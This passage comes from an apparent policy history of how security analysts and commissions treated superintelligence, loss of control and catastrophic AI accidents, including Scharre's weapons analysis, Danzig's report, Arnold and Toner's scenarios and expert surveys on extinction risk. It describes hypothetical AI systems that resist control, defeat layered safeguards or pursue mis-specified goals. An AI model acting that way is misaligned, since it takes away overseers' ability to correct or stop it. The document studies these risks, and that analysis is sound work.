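The criticism closest to the concern about superintelligence came from outside the security field. In a Vox newsletter that March, Piper (2021) called for more attempts at global collaboration "for the sake of all humans". The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and had published Suchman's critique, later argued in *US China AI Race* that talk of a race had also helped people resist calls to slow development and strengthen regulation. That complaint does not depend on a belief in superintelligence, but it is stronger if superintelligence is possible.

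### Why general AI got so little space

The commission's mandate only partly explains why it did not devote a full chapter to general AI. Congress had asked it to help advance AI, so the commissioners naturally wrote more about money and talent than about reasons for restraint. But Congress had also asked about the evolution of AI and how to manage it, and had defined AI to include systems that think like people, so the law allowed such a chapter.

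The time horizon does not explain much either. Many of the commission's targets were near. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* listed among the main recommendations a 2025 target for the Pentagon and a 2030 target for automating many intelligence tasks. But the commissioners also proposed a new academy to train technologists, new chip factories and a large, lasting increase in research. Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion a "down payment on future breakthroughs", and people who ask for public money on those terms should consider what the breakthroughs might do.

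The need for consensus probably mattered more. Fifteen people from business, science and government had to agree on every page, and a sentence about human extinction would have needed the approval of colleagues who might have found it embarrassing. The commission's handling of autonomous weapons shows the pressure to agree. Its first interim report said that it wanted to hear different sides of the argument before attempting to reach consensus, and the three organisations urged it to publish separate views if it failed, but it reached agreement. Nobody has shown that a commissioner proposed a stronger passage on general AI and was overruled, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

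The race frame fits the evidence best, because commissioners who saw AI as a race had a different view of what would be worst for the country. Work and Catz discussed the report at the Atlantic Council on 29 April 2021. Malloy (2021), in *Can the US win the AI race with China?*, reported their view that the United States was late in joining an "existential" struggle with China for supremacy in AI. After the commission closed, Schmidt and Bajraktari continued its work in a privately funded organisation, with the same emphasis on competition.

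The commission was aware of the extinction claim, because two of its members knew the subject well. Matheny had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In his 2007 paper "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction", he argued that preventing extinction could be worth a lot of money even if extinction was very unlikely, because so many future lives depend on it, and he worked through the example of asteroids.

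Matheny may have signed the final report because he thought that better testing, control over advanced chips and more expertise in government would help with every kind of AI risk, including the one he had studied, and that officials would accept these measures more readily without talk of extinction. He may instead have been outnumbered, or have agreed with the draft that general AI was decades away. The first explanation fits the kind of work CSET did, but the report does not show which is right.

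Horvitz knew the debate but was less worried. As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, he convened a panel in 2008 and 2009 on the long-term future of the field. Its members were generally sceptical that machines would improve themselves explosively, but they wanted more research on keeping complex systems predictable. He also started the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, whose first panel thought superhuman robots were probably impossible. The final report's short passage, which advises monitoring progress and keeping systems aligned with human values, broadly fits his views.

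His presence makes it less likely that the commissioners overlooked the claim, but it doesn't show that they suppressed it. At least one of the experts present may have believed that a few sentences were enough. Schmidt evidently came to want more, since he co-wrote a paper on superintelligence and national security in 2025.

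## Security studies that took superintelligence seriously

Almost four years before Matheny signed the commission's report, he received a study that was much blunter about superintelligence. Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan, two Harvard graduate students, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* for him when he was director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. The Belfer Center published it in July 2017, and CSIS and the Congressional Research Service both reused the title in 2018.

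### Allen and Chan's five measures

Allen and Chan compared AI with four technologies that had transformed national security: nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber tools and biotechnology. AI looked hard to manage on all five of the measures they used.

| Measure | Rating for AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive potential | High | AI will at least strengthen weapons and espionage, and superintelligence might threaten everyone |
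| Cost | Varied, potentially low | Research is expensive, but copying finished software is not |
| Complexity | Varied, potentially low | Few people can advance the field, but many can use the results |
| Overlap of military and civilian uses | High | Companies build much of the same technology for ordinary products |
| Difficulty of spying and monitoring | High | Outsiders can't easily tell what a laboratory's software is for |

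A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make these materials are expensive and hard to hide. Malicious software is cheap and easy to hide, but by 2017 it had rarely, if ever, killed anyone. Allen and Chan thought AI might be as destructive as nuclear bombs and as cheap as malicious software, which could make it worse than either.

Allen and Chan discuss superintelligence in their first measure. In a passage that the Washington Times (2017) quoted, they wrote that "speculative but plausible hypotheses" made general AI, and especially superintelligence, a "potentially existential threat to humanity". Six months earlier, JASON had told the Pentagon that most computer scientists thought such claims were at best uninformed. Allen and Chan had no new evidence about superintelligent machines, but they were judging whether the reasoning behind the claim could be right,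 while JASON was reporting what experts thought of it.

Most security analysts did not use a category like "speculative but plausible". It would have let them admit that nobody had data without treating the claim as fiction. But it gives officials no idea of the odds, and a one-in-five chance of extinction calls for a very different response from a one-in-a-million chance.

Allen and Chan also complained that other reports on AI and national security were conservative. AI had advanced much faster than researchers expected, and Allen and Chan thought officials had yet to consider many of its most transformative uses. If a field keeps beating expectations, predicting small changes can be as much of a gamble as predicting large ones, though analysts may think it safer because it is unlikely to draw ridicule.

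### What Allen and Chan recommended

They made eleven recommendations, which served three goals:

- **Preserving the American lead.** The Pentagon should run war games about AI, pay for long-term strategic analysis, choose research that gives a lasting advantage, and develop ways to attack and defend AI systems.
- **Supporting peaceful uses.** The government should spend more on basic research and work more closely with AI companies, partly through In-Q-Tel, the venture capital fund that serves the intelligence agencies.
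- **Reducing catastrophic risk.** Officials should study which uses of AI to restrict by treaty, set up organisations dedicated to AI safety in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, fund research on fail-safe systems, and find ways to counter AI forgeries.

All eleven recommendations would still stand without the sentence about superintelligence. AI would still rate high for destructive potential because of what it could do for weapons and espionage, and Allen and Chan based their advice on safety on history. They had found that safety improved in all four of the older fields once the government created formal, adequately funded organisations to manage it. That is a good reason to have such organisations, whether or not one accepts Bostrom's arguments. Research on fail-safes might also help with a superintelligence, but a device that grounds a drone when it loses contact with its operator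 would not be enough to stop a machine that had reason to resist.

Allen and Chan also drew a lesson from the United States' decision to give up biological weapons in 1969. They argued that the decision served the national interest because the weapons were becoming cheap and simple enough for weaker enemies to use, and concluded that the national interest changes as a technology changes. They could have taken this lesson further. If a superintelligence might destroy whoever built it, the United States would have an interest in stopping everyone, including itself, from building one carelessly, but Allen and Chan did not recommend working towards that.

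They were pessimistic about restraint in general. They recalled the 1899 attempt to ban attacks from the air, which did not prevent bombing in the First World War, and wrote that AI would probably be as "irresistible as aircraft". The comparison suits drones and spying software, which are useful to the side that has them. But a machine that its owners could not control would be useless to them, so states that believed the warning might find it easier to forgo.

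The Washington Times and Nextgov emphasized very different parts of the study. The Washington Times opened its column by saying that AI "ultimately could destroy humanity", then discussed robot assassins and a cheap drone with the range of a Canada goose. Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change War* (2017) led with the study's advice on war games. It also highlighted Allen's complaint, made in a Reddit Q&A, that the White House had not yet addressed AI's military implications.

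Allen's career did not suffer. In 2018 he co-wrote the CNAS paper on strategic competition that compared AI to electricity, and he later directed strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. His case suggests that an analyst could mention the extinction claim without being dismissed as a crank, at least by a client like Matheny, who had written about extinction himself. This is weak evidence, though, because it is only one case and the 132-page study gave the claim a single cautious sentence.

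### A column for superintelligence

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (2017), a study partly funded by the Dutch defence ministry, gave superintelligence a more prominent place. De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs, who worked at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, asked what small and medium-sized countries should do about AI. Like Allen and Chan, they were dissatisfied with what others had written. They called the public literature on military AI small and "remarkably conventional", because most of it assumed that armed forces would go on doing the same things with better tools.

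Their main table has three columns, for narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence. Its four rows define defence increasingly broadly, starting with the armed forces, then adding the ministry that supports them, all the government bodies concerned with security, and finally a broad "ecosystem" of partners outside government. They observed that most writing on the subject dealt only with narrow AI helping existing forces do their existing jobs. They argued that because the United States and China would spend enormous sums on this, a small country should watch the leaders and buy what suited it. It would get better value from the other areas in the table, especially from using AI to prevent conflict and make society more resilient. For superintelligence applied to the whole ecosystem, they called for a "fundamental rethink of defense".

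De Spiegeleire and colleagues wrote that most experts expected general AI by mid-century, with superintelligence following relatively quickly. The Congressional Research Service told Congress in 2018 that general AI was many decades away. Both statements are consistent with general AI arriving in 2050. But the Dutch team pointed out that mid-century was "within the time horizon of current long-term defense planning". Warships and aircraft can serve for thirty years or more, so a ministry that plans for them that far ahead can hardly dismiss 2050 as too distant to consider.

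De Spiegeleire and colleagues based their case for worrying about superintelligence on human evolution. People are slow, have no claws or venom, and raise children who stay helpless for years, yet came to dominate every other animal. The researchers cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari's figure that about 200 genera of large land mammals existed some 70,000 years ago, when human thinking is supposed to have changed, and only about 100 by the time farming began. They inferred that the arrival of something more intelligent than people needed "extraordinarily careful human consideration".

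The Neanderthal comparison is close to Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, and it has the same gap. Evolution made people compete for food and territory, but engineers need not build machines that do so. Closing the gap takes something like Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources. The Dutch version usefully adds that Neanderthals were stronger than our ancestors and had bigger brains. De Spiegeleire and colleagues thought our ancestors won because they cooperated with strangers and shared what they knew. If that is right, the danger may come from large numbers of systems that pool their knowledge rather than from one genius machine, and Robin Hanson's doubt that a single project could outpace the world would be less reassuring.

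They overstated the support for their view when they wrote that most analysts expected major, perhaps existential, threats from superintelligence. JASON and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had both reported that most AI researchers were sceptical. The difference may be due to who was counted, since people who chose to write about superintelligence were more likely to fear it.

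The claim did change their advice. The last of their seven recommendations was to start thinking about superintelligence and to engage with the people already working on it, which might also open new ways of talking to China and Russia. They imagined governments joining together "behind the flag of homo sapiens" to work on controlling AI, perhaps at the suggestion of a smaller power. They also recommended discussing the Asilomar principles, from a January 2017 Future of Life Institute conference, and reprinted them as an appendix. One principle is that superintelligence should benefit all humanity rather than only one state or organisation.

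This was modest, since a ministry can "start thinking" with very little effort. It also suited the client, because a country that cannot win a race gives up nothing by proposing cooperation. De Spiegeleire and colleagues expected governments to cooperate on control while "gearing up their own AI capabilities", but did not explain how governments could do both. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, rivals who fear each other's success take fewer precautions, so building up capabilities could undo some of the benefits of cooperation.

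The study credited the Dutch defence organisation with having already begun to move in the proposed direction, but its evidence concerned AI and the idea of an ecosystem, not superintelligence. Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the study, later worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

### RAND's workshops on nuclear war

In 2015, Edward Geist called superintelligence mostly a distraction and urged people to worry instead about AI's effect on nuclear weapons. He went on to study that effect at RAND. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018) drew on a series of workshops with experts on AI and nuclear security. The workshops looked ahead to 2040, according to RAND's summary, which OODA Loop reproduced.

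Geist and Lohn's central worry grew out of Geist's earlier one about hidden submarines. If AI became good at finding submarines and mobile missiles in large amounts of sensor data, a country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to fire first. A mistaken belief that a rival had such AI could create the same pressure. They thought this could happen by 2040 with only modest technical progress.

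The experts disagreed about the danger. Some doubted that AI would be capable enough to matter, some wanted to keep it well away from nuclear decisions, and others worried mostly that an enemy would deceive it. Geist and Lohn also thought a machine that made fewer mistakes than people might calm a crisis, although armed forces might start relying on such machines before the machines were ready.

RAND's study of AI and nuclear war does not depend on superintelligence for its argument or for its advice that nuclear powers should build institutions to limit the risk. Nobody had data on a nuclear war caused by AI, so RAND gathered people who knew different parts of the subject, set a date more than twenty years away and worked through what might happen. Any think tank could have held the same kind of workshop on loss of control, which weakens the excuse that analysts could not study a superintelligent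 machine because none existed.

The press presented the paper as serious partly by contrasting it with science fiction. The World Economic Forum (2018) said the danger was not "the killer robots of Hollywood blockbusters" and quoted Lohn: "This isn't just a movie scenario". Browne's headline, *AI could lead to a nuclear war by 2040, US think-tank warns*, included the workshops' time horizon, which a reader could easily mistake for the date of a predicted war.

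RAND's interests changed a great deal afterwards. Matheny became its president in 2022. By 2025, when it worked with Perry World House on general AI, RAND had a programme called the Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, funded by philanthropic gifts and RAND's own income. Geist changed subjects too. RAND's list of his publications includes a 2025 paper on what even superintelligent computers can't do and a 2026 paper on finding common ground in debates about AGI strategy.

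### Scharre's chapter on the demon

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) is about autonomous weapons, a subject he knew from leading the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive. But one chapter, titled "Summoning the Demon" after Musk's remark at MIT, is about general AI. In it he explains why some people expect a very intelligent machine to be hard to control, and presents the arguments of people who thought the fear was premature or misplaced. The CNAS primer, which Scharre co-wrote the same year, has no such discussion.

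The chapter had little effect on the book's conclusions, which concern weapons. Scharre was sceptical that states would agree to a complete ban on autonomous weapons. He considered narrower measures, such as prohibiting those that target people, agreeing on rules of the road for the rest, and adopting a general principle that people must exercise judgment in war. These measures suit the book's subject, and Scharre explained the larger fear fairly, so he did not also need to propose a policy for it. They might still help a little, since a machine that escaped control would be less dangerous if weapons still needed a person's approval.

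*Army of None* reached far more people than most think-tank reports. Bill Gates put it on his list of the best books of 2018, though his interest was in the weapons. The following year, Scharre told readers of *Foreign Affairs* that there was no need to fear a robot uprising, so he does not seem to have become more worried about general AI.

### Kissinger's essay

Henry Kissinger had more standing in foreign policy than anyone else who wrote about the subject. In "How the Enlightenment Ends", published in The Atlantic in 2018, he recalled a conference session on AI a few years earlier, where he heard about a program that was learning to master Go. He began to wonder how such machines would affect human thought.

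Kissinger had three main concerns. A machine might misunderstand its instructions because it lacks context. It might do what people asked but change their values along the way. A Go program, for example, plays only to win, while people also play to learn about themselves. Or a machine might reach the right answer without being able to explain how. His only mention of the science fiction scenario in which machines turn on their makers was to say that misunderstood instructions were more likely.

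Kissinger seems to have thought he was setting the extinction claim aside, but the danger he emphasized is very close to the one Bostrom described. Bostrom's paper-clip machine also does harm by taking a careless instruction literally, not by turning on its makers. Kissinger was writing about the end of an age of reason and did not predict extinction, but he suggested that human history might go the way of the Incas, who met a Spanish culture they could not understand.

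Kissinger asked the government to appoint a presidential commission of eminent thinkers and warned that an effort begun too late would fail. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI that August, but not because of his essay. Representative Elise Stefanik had introduced a bill for it in March, before the essay appeared. The commission's members were mostly executives and technologists, while Kissinger wanted philosophers and humanists to have a say.

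The essay mainly made the subject respectable, which is probably why the three organisations that wrote to the commission in 2020 cited it. In 2021 Kissinger published *The Age of AI* with Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher.

### Inside the armed forces

In the summer of 2016, while JASON was hearing its speakers, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment also ran a study on AI, titled "(Artificial) Intelligence: What Questions Should DoD Be Asking?" The office, which Andrew Marshall had run from 1973 until 2015, was the department's internal think tank for long-term questions, so it was a natural place to ask about general AI. But much of its work stayed inside the government, and the public record does not show what the study changed, if anything. The study is a reason to read the Pentagon's published documents with caution, since officials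 may have discussed more in private.

An essay in War Room, the online journal of the Army War College, went further than any of these works. It proposed five premises to guide national security policy on AI: superintelligence is realistic, its makers will probably be outside the military-industrial complex, they will develop it without limits, their interests will differ from those of the United States, and the result will threaten humanity as a whole. The essay thus treats the extinction claim as a starting point for policy. It also avoids a weakness of the race frame, because a government that watches only its rivals' armed forces would miss a superintelligence built by a start-up or a university. But the premises are very strong, and an official who doubted even one, such as that developers will accept no limits, would have reason to reject the whole set.

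## Catastrophic accidents without superintelligence

An official who rejected every premise of the War Room essay could still worry that AI might kill a great many people by accident. A catastrophic accident is unintended mass harm caused by a system that fails or interacts with other systems in ways its makers did not foresee. It requires neither general AI nor a machine with its own goals, so analysts could warn about it without predicting whether or when superintelligence would arrive.

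### Why some accidents are normal

Much of this work draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents however carefully people run them. Complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody expects, and tight coupling means that each failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A large hospital is complex but has some slack, because doctors can use paper for a day if the computers fail. An assembly line has little slack, but when it stops everyone can see why. Perrow worried about systems such as nuclear power plants, which are both complex and tightly coupled.

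Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applied Perrow's theory to weapons that choose their own targets. He began with Perrow's main example, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, shutting off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but a valve they needed had been left closed, and a repair tag for other equipment covered its warning light. The reactor shut itself down, but the core was still hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and its faulty indicator light did not show the problem.

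By then, 13 seconds had passed. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion. Each fault was minor and preventable, but nobody had imagined that they would occur together.

Rare accidents also become likely with enough use. If each use independently has a probability *p* of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that chance is 63 per cent after 10,000 uses and 95 per cent after 30,000. Scharre pointed out that an official might approve a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance per encounter of attacking friendly forces because that sounds safe, but in a war with two million encounters it would attack them about 200 times.

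### Patriot missiles and a Soviet false alarm

Scharre's best military evidence is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a Patriot's computer misclassified a British Tornado as a missile. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft also failed, as it often had in training, and the operator approved the shot. Army investigators later criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question".

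Commanders then kept the batteries on standby. On 2 April one of them detected a missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Its crew brought it to "ready" without realising that it was in automatic mode, so it fired. Investigators never established why it hit an American F/A-18. The strikes on the two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war.

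Human judgment had worked better in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a real first strike would involve far more, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Scharre argued that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

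He concluded that a weapon's danger depends on how often it fails and how much damage it can do before a person corrects it. He compared four weapons for attacking enemy radars, two of them hypothetical, and asked what would happen if each began to mistake friendly radars for hostile ones.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Damage before a person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes | A person, before launch | One wrong target at most |
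| Harpy, a drone that searches for over two and a half hours and destroys itself in its attack | The weapon | One wrong target for each Harpy already in the air |
| Reusable drone that asks permission (hypothetical) | A person, for each strike | Usually one wrong target |
| Reusable drone that does not ask (hypothetical) | The weapon | A wrong target for every missile it carries |

The same software fault is therefore much worse in the last weapon than in the first. It is worse still in a whole fleet, because thousands of copies of one program, unlike thousands of soldiers, may all make the same mistake in the same way. Scharre feared that such weapons could kill large numbers of their own side's troops or start a war by accident. Opposing weapons might also set each other off in a "flash war", similar to the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall of nearly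 10 per cent in American share prices within minutes.

None of Scharre's cases was a catastrophe on that scale, however. He infers that larger disasters could happen with more weapons and fewer people able to stop them. The inference is reasonable, but normal accident theory doesn't predict how soon such a disaster would come. Any accident with a constant chance above zero will happen if people run the risk for long enough.

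The US Navy's submarine record suggests that discipline can postpone an accident for a very long time. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It then introduced a strict safety programme, SUBSAFE, and by 2003 had lost no submarine certified under it. Scholars call organisations with such records high-reliability organisations. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) drew on research into these organisations, as well as Perrow's work, to build a framework for the risks of AI. Scharre admired SUBSAFE but thought it impossible to hold all military users of autonomous weapons worldwide to the same standard.

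He also doubted that anyone could estimate the risk accurately. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate more than a thousand times higher than the managers' estimate. Hagemann had told the White House that nobody could put a number on the risk of runaway AI, as if that were a reason to discount it, but the NASA managers' estimate shows that a risk can be given a number and still be badly underestimated.

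### Danzig on superiority and security

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, extended the argument from one type of weapon to the whole American pursuit of better technology. He had written in 2011 about how badly defence planners predict the future. In *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018), which covers synthetic biology as well as AI and autonomous systems, he argued that military superiority "is not synonymous with security".

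Superiority in military technology makes the United States safer mainly by deterring attacks, but deterrence has no effect on accidents such as those caused by software bugs. New technology also spreads soon after its invention, so American advances give destructive power to countries that will probably spend less on safety. As more armed forces acquire complex systems, those systems can interact in more ways. Ten systems can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Nobody can test most of these pairs in advance because rivals keep their systems secret.

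Danzig concluded that progress towards superiority would increase the risk of losing control. He expected accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", meaning behaviour that nobody designed but that arises when many parts interact. He predicted that the American security establishment would lose control of its own creations "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways". He did not think anyone could estimate the risk reliably or eliminate it.

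Danzig's argument is weakest on how much of this danger comes from American progress. AI companies were publishing much of their research openly in 2018, so AI would have spread even if the Pentagon had done nothing, and restraint by the United States alone might not have reduced the risk much. But Danzig accepted the reasons for seeking superiority and did not ask for restraint. He wanted officials to stop assuming that superiority would protect them from everything.

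He made three main proposals:

- **Plan for accidents.** The armed forces should move some of the effort they spend preparing for attacks to preparing for mishaps.
- **Design for failure.** Engineers should build systems that limit the damage when they fail and are easy to recover. The insecurity of computer networks showed how expensive it is to add control after people have come to depend on a technology.
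- **Work with opponents.** The United States should seek agreed reporting systems, shared controls, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties, because a virus or an AI system that another country releases by accident could harm Americans too.

The last proposal goes well beyond what most security analysts recommended. If an accident at a Chinese laboratory can kill Americans, the United States has a selfish reason to want those laboratories to be careful, whereas in the racing model, fear of losing makes both sides careless.

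Scharre recommended keeping a person "in the loop", approving each attack, wherever communications allowed it. Danzig thought this safeguard had little value and would have less over time. According to Breaking Defense (2018), he warned that decisions probably reach the operator too late. His model for safeguards was the protections around nuclear weapons, which range from physical locks to arms control.

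The Patriot accidents support both Danzig and Scharre. A person approved the shot at the Tornado, as Danzig would expect. But people also halted the batteries after each mistake, and Scharre claimed only that a human could keep one wrong shot from becoming twenty. His argument weakens as weapons get faster, because the person has to notice the first mistake before the machine makes more.

### Arnold and Toner's scenarios

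In *AI Accidents*, a CSET policy brief, Arnold and Toner (2021) extended the argument beyond the armed forces to hospitals, factories and power grids. They sorted failures into three types, following DeepMind's safety researchers, and illustrated each type with invented stories, most based on real events.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | One of the scenarios | Real events behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
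| Robustness | The system receives inputs unlike those it learned from | A missile-defence system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for launches and fires interceptors, and Chinese commanders order a retaliatory strike | Petrov's false alarm, and the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner |
| Specification | The system does what people asked, not what they wanted | Factory software with orders to minimise outages on a packaging line wrecks the machines that make the chips, so that there is nothing to package | A program that played video games in unexpected ways, and a cyberattack on a German steel mill |
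| Assurance | People cannot monitor or control the system while it runs | An autopilot counteracts the pilots' attempts to correct it, and the aircraft hits a hotel | The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners |

Arnold and Toner were right to call their scenarios fictional but plausible. Other analysts had used the word "fiction" to end discussion of superintelligence. Arnold and Toner used short fictions to make officials think about failures that had not happened yet, and they reduced the risk of ridicule by citing precedents for most of the stories.

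They expected severe accidents to be more likely where competitors are in a hurry, where systems are complex or too fast for people to interrupt, where users are untrained or distracted, and where many copies of one system are in use. They also warned that flawed models might stay in service for decades, since airlines and federal agencies still relied on COBOL, a programming language from 1960. To reduce the danger, they wanted the government to:

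- collect reports of accidents and near misses, as it does for aviation
- pay for AI safety research, which received almost none of the billions that government and industry spent on AI
- develop safety standards and a national platform for testing systems
- cooperate with other countries, possibly including China.

Arnold and Toner never mentioned superintelligence, but they raised a related worry that an AI system "might even actively resist being controlled", either because someone designed it to or because it learned to during training. Their scenarios include only designed resistance, in the autopilot's stabilising feature. Learned resistance would have been much harder for the officials they were advising to deal with.

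### Where accidents and extinction differ

The accident these analysts feared and the extinction Bostrom feared differ on four main points.

| | Catastrophic accident | Extinction claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Faults, misunderstandings and unforeseen interactions | A very capable machine whose goals conflict with human survival |
| Scale | From a few deaths to a nuclear war | Everyone |
| Goals of its own | Unnecessary, since the system may simply malfunction | Essential, since the machine works against people who try to stop it |
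| Remedy | Testing, fail-safes, accident reports, agreements with rivals | Goals that are safe from the start, and controls that work even if the machine tries to defeat them |

Accidents without superintelligence overlap somewhat with the extinction risk from superintelligence. A nuclear war that began by accident could destroy civilisation. The factory software in Arnold and Toner's story wrecks the machines for much the same reason that Bostrom's paper-clip maker destroys the world, because someone gave it a goal that left out most of what people care about. The factory software differs mainly in ability, since it has no information about its managers and makes no plans to outwit them.

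Accidents and superintelligence differ most in their remedies. Engineers guard against faults by adding independent safeguards. If three independent safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, all three will fail together once in a million times. That calculation no longer works if something is looking for the one situation in which all three fail. Scharre made this point about human enemies, writing that a military system is harder to keep safe than a power plant because opponents will hunt for its weaknesses. Bostrom's machine would be an opponent of this kind inside the system, and it would first have to get past Scharre's main safeguard, the person who can halt it.

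Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from each crash, but no one would be left to learn from human extinction. Reports of smaller failures are still worth collecting because they might warn of a larger one.

### A substitute or a way in

Discussing accidents could have led officials to the larger question of superintelligence. In a footnote, Scharre wrote that general AI might overcome the rigidity of existing machines but would bring "other potentially more serious challenges", and referred readers to Bostrom. Two years later he devoted a chapter of *Army of None* to those challenges.

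Open Philanthropy paid for Danzig's report in 2017 under its programme on global catastrophic risks, then recommended a further $400,352 so that he could take the report's ideas to American officials and security leaders abroad. Scharre hosted the launch in June 2018, and the speakers included a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from IARPA and DARPA (CNAS, 2018). Matthijs Maas, who had co-written the Dutch study with a column for superintelligence, also used Perrow's theory in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018) to draw lessons for governing the deployment of AI.

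These examples concern people who already knew about superintelligence or worked with people who did. They do not show that any official moved from worrying about Patriot missiles to worrying about the superintelligence Bostrom described.

The papers mostly discussed accidents instead of superintelligence. Danzig's summary does not mention superintelligence, and neither do Arnold and Toner. This gap was hard to see because security analysts and people who feared extinction both used the term "loss of control." Scharre defined it as any situation in which a system stops doing what its operator intended, which would include a thermostat overheating an empty house. People who feared extinction meant that nobody would be able to correct or stop the machine. An official who had read all three papers could believe that the Pentagon was working on loss of control without ever having considered the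 second meaning.

Discussing accidents instead of superintelligence did less harm than ridicule or an indefinite wait, because it got officials to discuss real failures and gave them reasons to fund safety research and talk to rivals. It also undermined the assumption that AI would be safe until it became general. By 2025 the phrase "loss of control" had reached legislators. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cited California's Senate Bill 53 and a federal bill on evaluating AI risk. It also distinguished degrees of loss of control. With such a scale, an analyst could have placed a misfiring Patriot missile system near one end and Bostrom's superintelligence at the other, and asked officials how much of that range they were prepared to plan for.

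## What the evidence of the time supported

How much of that range officials should have planned for depended partly on how likely its far end was. Nobody had data on superintelligent machines, so the best evidence between 2014 and 2022 was what AI researchers expected, how accurate earlier forecasts had been, and what the newest systems could do.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Two groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted, one on the philosophy of AI and the other on general AI. The third group was members of a Greek AI association, and the fourth was 100 of the most cited authors in the field. A short version of the paper came out in 2014, the same year as Bostrom's book.

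*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Dafoe, a co-author, was describing this survey in his Boston talk. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Grace and others, 2022) put nearly the same questions to people who had published at the 2021 conferences.

| | Müller and Bostrom | Grace and colleagues | AI Impacts |
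|---|---|---|---|
| When | 2012–2013 | May–June 2016 | June–August 2022 |
| Replies | 170 of 549 (31%) | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) |
| What the machine can do | "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | The same |
| 50% chance of it by | 2040 | 2061 | 2059 |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome, mean | 18% | 9% | 14% |
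| The same, median | Not reported | 5% | 5% |

Müller and Bostrom called the worst outcome "existential catastrophe", and the later surveys gave human extinction as an example of the worst outcome. Some respondents may have been thinking of other disasters, such as a permanent dictatorship.

The 18 per cent in the first survey is the least reliable figure. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from the conferences on general AI, where the mean was 24 per cent. The mean was 8 per cent among the most cited authors and 6 per cent in the Greek association, but those two groups supplied only 55 replies. Grace and colleagues were more careful. Their invitation did not mention the subject, so it was less likely to attract people with strong views, and they compared respondents with researchers who had not replied. Respondents came from similar regions to non-respondents but were somewhat newer to the field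 and less cited.

Averages also hide how widely the researchers disagreed. In 2022, 48 per cent of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, while 25 per cent gave it no chance.

### What the wording did to the answers

Grace and colleagues asked most of the researchers they surveyed when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The questions are nearly the same, but the average forecast reached a 50 per cent chance after 45 years with the first wording and 122 years with the second. Some researchers named the year in which the chance would reach a given level, while others gave the chance by a given year. Those who named a year expected the machines about 29 per cent sooner.

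Answers about disaster also differed between questions. In 2022 AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10 per cent, although a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. AI Impacts suggested that the difference was due to chance, since different people answered each question, or that a more specific story sounds more believable.

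Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran another survey in 2019 with reworded questions, published in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). According to AI Impacts, the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 2 per cent chance. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, the security scholars who ranked superintelligence below misplaced trust in algorithms in *Policy Roundtable*, co-authored the paper. They left out the reason for that ranking, which their survey could have supplied.

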